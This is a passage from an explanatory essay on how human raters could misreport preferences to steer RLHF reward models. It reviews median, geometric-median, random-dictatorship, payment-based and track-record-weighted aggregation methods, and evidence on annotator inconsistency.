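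The first term is too optimistic when opinions are lopsided. The proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean, which is true if the weights are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of raters have a weight of 0.1 and 40% have a weight of −0.9, the median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.3. The method then provides a feature that does more harm than good, and adding raters doesn't fix this.

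The assumption about independent features is also demanding. More detail usually makes an answer longer, and more caution may make it less helpful. If the features move together, lying can pay again. Here the system can give only a short answer or a long one, and the long one has one more unit of both detail and length:

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on length | Value of the long answer over the short one |
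|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Cara | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Median | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The short answer wins under the median weights, and two of the three raters prefer it. But if Ana pretends not to mind length, the median weight on length rises to −1, the long answer gains a value of 2 − 1 = 1, and the system chooses it, as Ana wanted. If the system could add detail without adding length, it would give Ana exactly what she wants without her pretending.

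Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the examples they use against earlier methods, since those examples also involve only two answers. The median would still stop the British-spelling trick from working, because ten of the eleven raters give spelling a weight of zero.

### The geometric median

Taking a separate median for each feature ignores how the features relate to each other. A natural alternative is the geometric median. If each rater's weights are a point in space, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the raters' points. With a single feature, it is the ordinary median.

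*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometric median as a tug-of-war in which everyone pulls the result toward their own point with equal force, however far away they are. A minority therefore can't move the result arbitrarily far, as a single person can with an average. But a rater can still change the direction of their pull by misreporting their point.

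Their simplest example has three raters. Suppose one rater's point is (0, 0), another's is extremely far to the right, and the third wants the result to be (0, 10). The result is the point where their three equal pulls cancel, which requires the pulls to be 120 degrees apart. If the third rater is honest, the result is about (2.9, 5), which is 5.8 from what they want. If they exaggerate and report (0, 15), the result is about (4.3, 7.5), which is only 5 from what they want.

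In this example, honest reporting leaves the result about 15% further from the rater's target than strategic reporting does. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper bound that holds for every group, though a rater can gain a lot only if their target is in a very particular place. In a large group whose members' points are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, the ratio almost certainly has an upper bound, which depends on how opinions are spread.

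When opinions differ mainly along one line, such as left to right in politics, a strategic rater does best by reporting a point closer to that line. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised than the raters' true opinions, which strengthens the incentive to misreport. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that raters could end up ignoring every issue except the most divisive one. They suggest rescaling the space before taking the median so that each rater's pull along the divisive line counts for less.

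### Drawing a rater by lot

A random dictatorship picks one rater at random and trains the system to do what that rater wants. It is strategy-proof because a rater's report matters only if they are picked, and then they get what they asked for. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a way to train AI systems that choose between two options at a time.

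The developer can draw a new rater for each question rather than hand the whole system to one person. This gives everybody the same expected benefit, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match it, or come as close as the developer likes, by randomizing its answers. In the Pell Grant example, such a model would mention the grant about one time in five.

That is better for low-income students than never hearing of the grant, but it still gives no extra weight to their much stronger interest. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable benefit when a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose.

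They then estimated the loss using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four cases, the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit. When people disagreed about kidneys and food donations, they mostly disagreed about how much something mattered, and seldom about whether it was good or bad. In the chatbot data, the random dictatorship left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total benefit. They treated everyone's choices as honest, so the estimates measure the loss from using a random dictatorship but not how much manipulation it would prevent.

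Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled training can be strategy-proof. Their result differs from the four-answer example because the models use their scores differently. Their model picks each answer in a pair about as often as the raters did. The rater who falsely claims that C and D are better than A would make the model choose C and D over A more often, which the rater dislikes. In the earlier example, the chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer, so the lie's only effect is to replace A with B. Developers train real chatbots to score highly, so such lies probably still help raters somewhat.

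The result also requires that honest raters always choose the answer they prefer. A rater who honestly picks a slightly better answer only 60% of the time could gain by always picking it.

### Charging raters

Payments can also discourage lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of one model, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals. Each group submits its own reward model, and the provider trains a language model to maximise the groups' total reward while staying close to the original model.

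If the provider doesn't charge for influence, almost every group has a reason to exaggerate. A group's reported rewards must add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1, so it can't multiply them all by ten. But it can understate its reward from the answer it likes least, which makes the trained model more likely to give answers the group prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that this benefits the group whatever the other groups report, as long as it prefers some answers to others and values every answer at least a little.

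Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. For example, one department might prefer a formal chatbot while two others would each gain $2,000 from a casual one. If the first department claims that the formal version is worth $5,000 to it, it wins and pays $4,000. It comes out $1,000 ahead if the claim is true, but if the formal version is really worth $3,000, it loses $1,000 by exaggerating.

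Sun and colleagues tested the idea on real training runs and found that misreporting would have been advantageous without the charges, and that the charges removed the incentive. The method suits customers who buy a shared service. It seems hard to apply to annotators who earn an hourly wage, because it would mean charging them for their opinions.

### Weighting raters by their record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid money by paying raters in influence. In each round, raters give the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer combines these figures in a weighted average, trains the model and later learns which answers its customers preferred. Each rater's weight is then multiplied by

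1 − α × (average squared error),

where α controls how fast inaccurate raters lose influence.

The squared error is the Brier penalty, so a rater who wants as much weight as possible should be honest. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A rater who believes 70% each time has an expected squared error of 0.21 if honest and 0.30 if they always report 100%. After 100 rounds, the honest rater can expect about three times the exaggerator's weight. Over time, the weighted average also becomes about as accurate as the best single rater. Hao and Duan confirmed this with simulated raters.

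The proof assumes that raters value weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real strategists would want to influence what the model does. Such a rater could gain weight by being honest about questions they don't care about, then use it by lying about the ones they do. In the last round, they would have no reason to protect their weight.

This difference in motive also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median is not truthful. Their raters want their own report to be the median, so they try to guess where it will be.

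Customers' choices are also a questionable standard of accuracy. If a low-income rater honestly prefers answers about the Pell Grant but most customers prefer something else, that rater's feedback would count for less each round. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the developer can't collect feedback from many workers in each round, but it still rewards accuracy.

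### Inconsistent raters are not strategists

These papers show that raters can gain by lying, but not how often they do it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategic rating and ideology as possible problems with raters. There is much better evidence about carelessness and unstable opinions than about strategic rating.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to similar items on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of these pairs in one dataset and 37% in another. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100, then gave a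 reworded version 0. Excluding inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given different scores to identical text. They attributed 25 to annotators having no real opinion and 14 to opinions made up on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a genuine view that had not yet settled. They had no category for strategic rating, but it would explain these cases poorly, since someone who wants a chatbot to refuse more requests gains nothing by rating the same request 100 one day and 0 the next.

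A strategic annotator who wants a lower harm score would give a low rating every time. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would therefore keep this person and increase their share of the ratings.

The 18.6% figure gives some idea of how much a faction could achieve. Removing the less consistent annotators was enough to reverse these majorities, so many of them must have been narrow, and a modest number of people voting the same way might have reversed them too.

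Disagreement among raters is no better as a test for lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. The answers explained 89% of the variation when raters judged helpfulness and 77% when they judged harmlessness, but only 53% when the two sets of ratings were combined. That drop came from raters following different instructions, but honest differences in values or a group of lying raters could cause a similar one.

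### Hired raters and users with a stake

A hired annotator usually has little to gain from steering a reward model, and one person in a large pool supplies only a small share of the data. Employers can also check annotators' work by including questions with known answers or repeating earlier ones. Annotators who fear losing their jobs may give the answers they think are expected, which moves their reports closer to the group's.

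*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) discusses the ChatGPT feature that sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Users know their own questions better than any annotator could, but nobody pays them to choose carefully, and the developer can't plant test questions in their conversations.

Raters can also choose what to ask about. A company's staff could ask a chatbot about the company's products every day and always choose the more flattering answer. If few other people ask about those products, a small group could supply most of the comparisons on the subject. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect activists, companies and politicians to try this kind of thing wherever they can easily influence an algorithm.

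Hao and Duan cite wet bias, the tendency of some weather forecasters to overstate the chance of rain, as a real precedent. They suggest that forecasters do this to gain influence over a combined forecast. A simpler explanation is that people complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. Either way, forecasting the weather for an audience is very different from rating responses for a reward model.

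Cai and Li propose a way to filter out careless users. The developer shows users pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and tracks how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If attentive users pick it 70% of the time, a user who clicks at random will pick it about 50% of the time, and one who pays attention half the time about 60%. The developer trains only on the choices of users who seem attentive. But the company's staff could pass this test by choosing carefully on every other subject.
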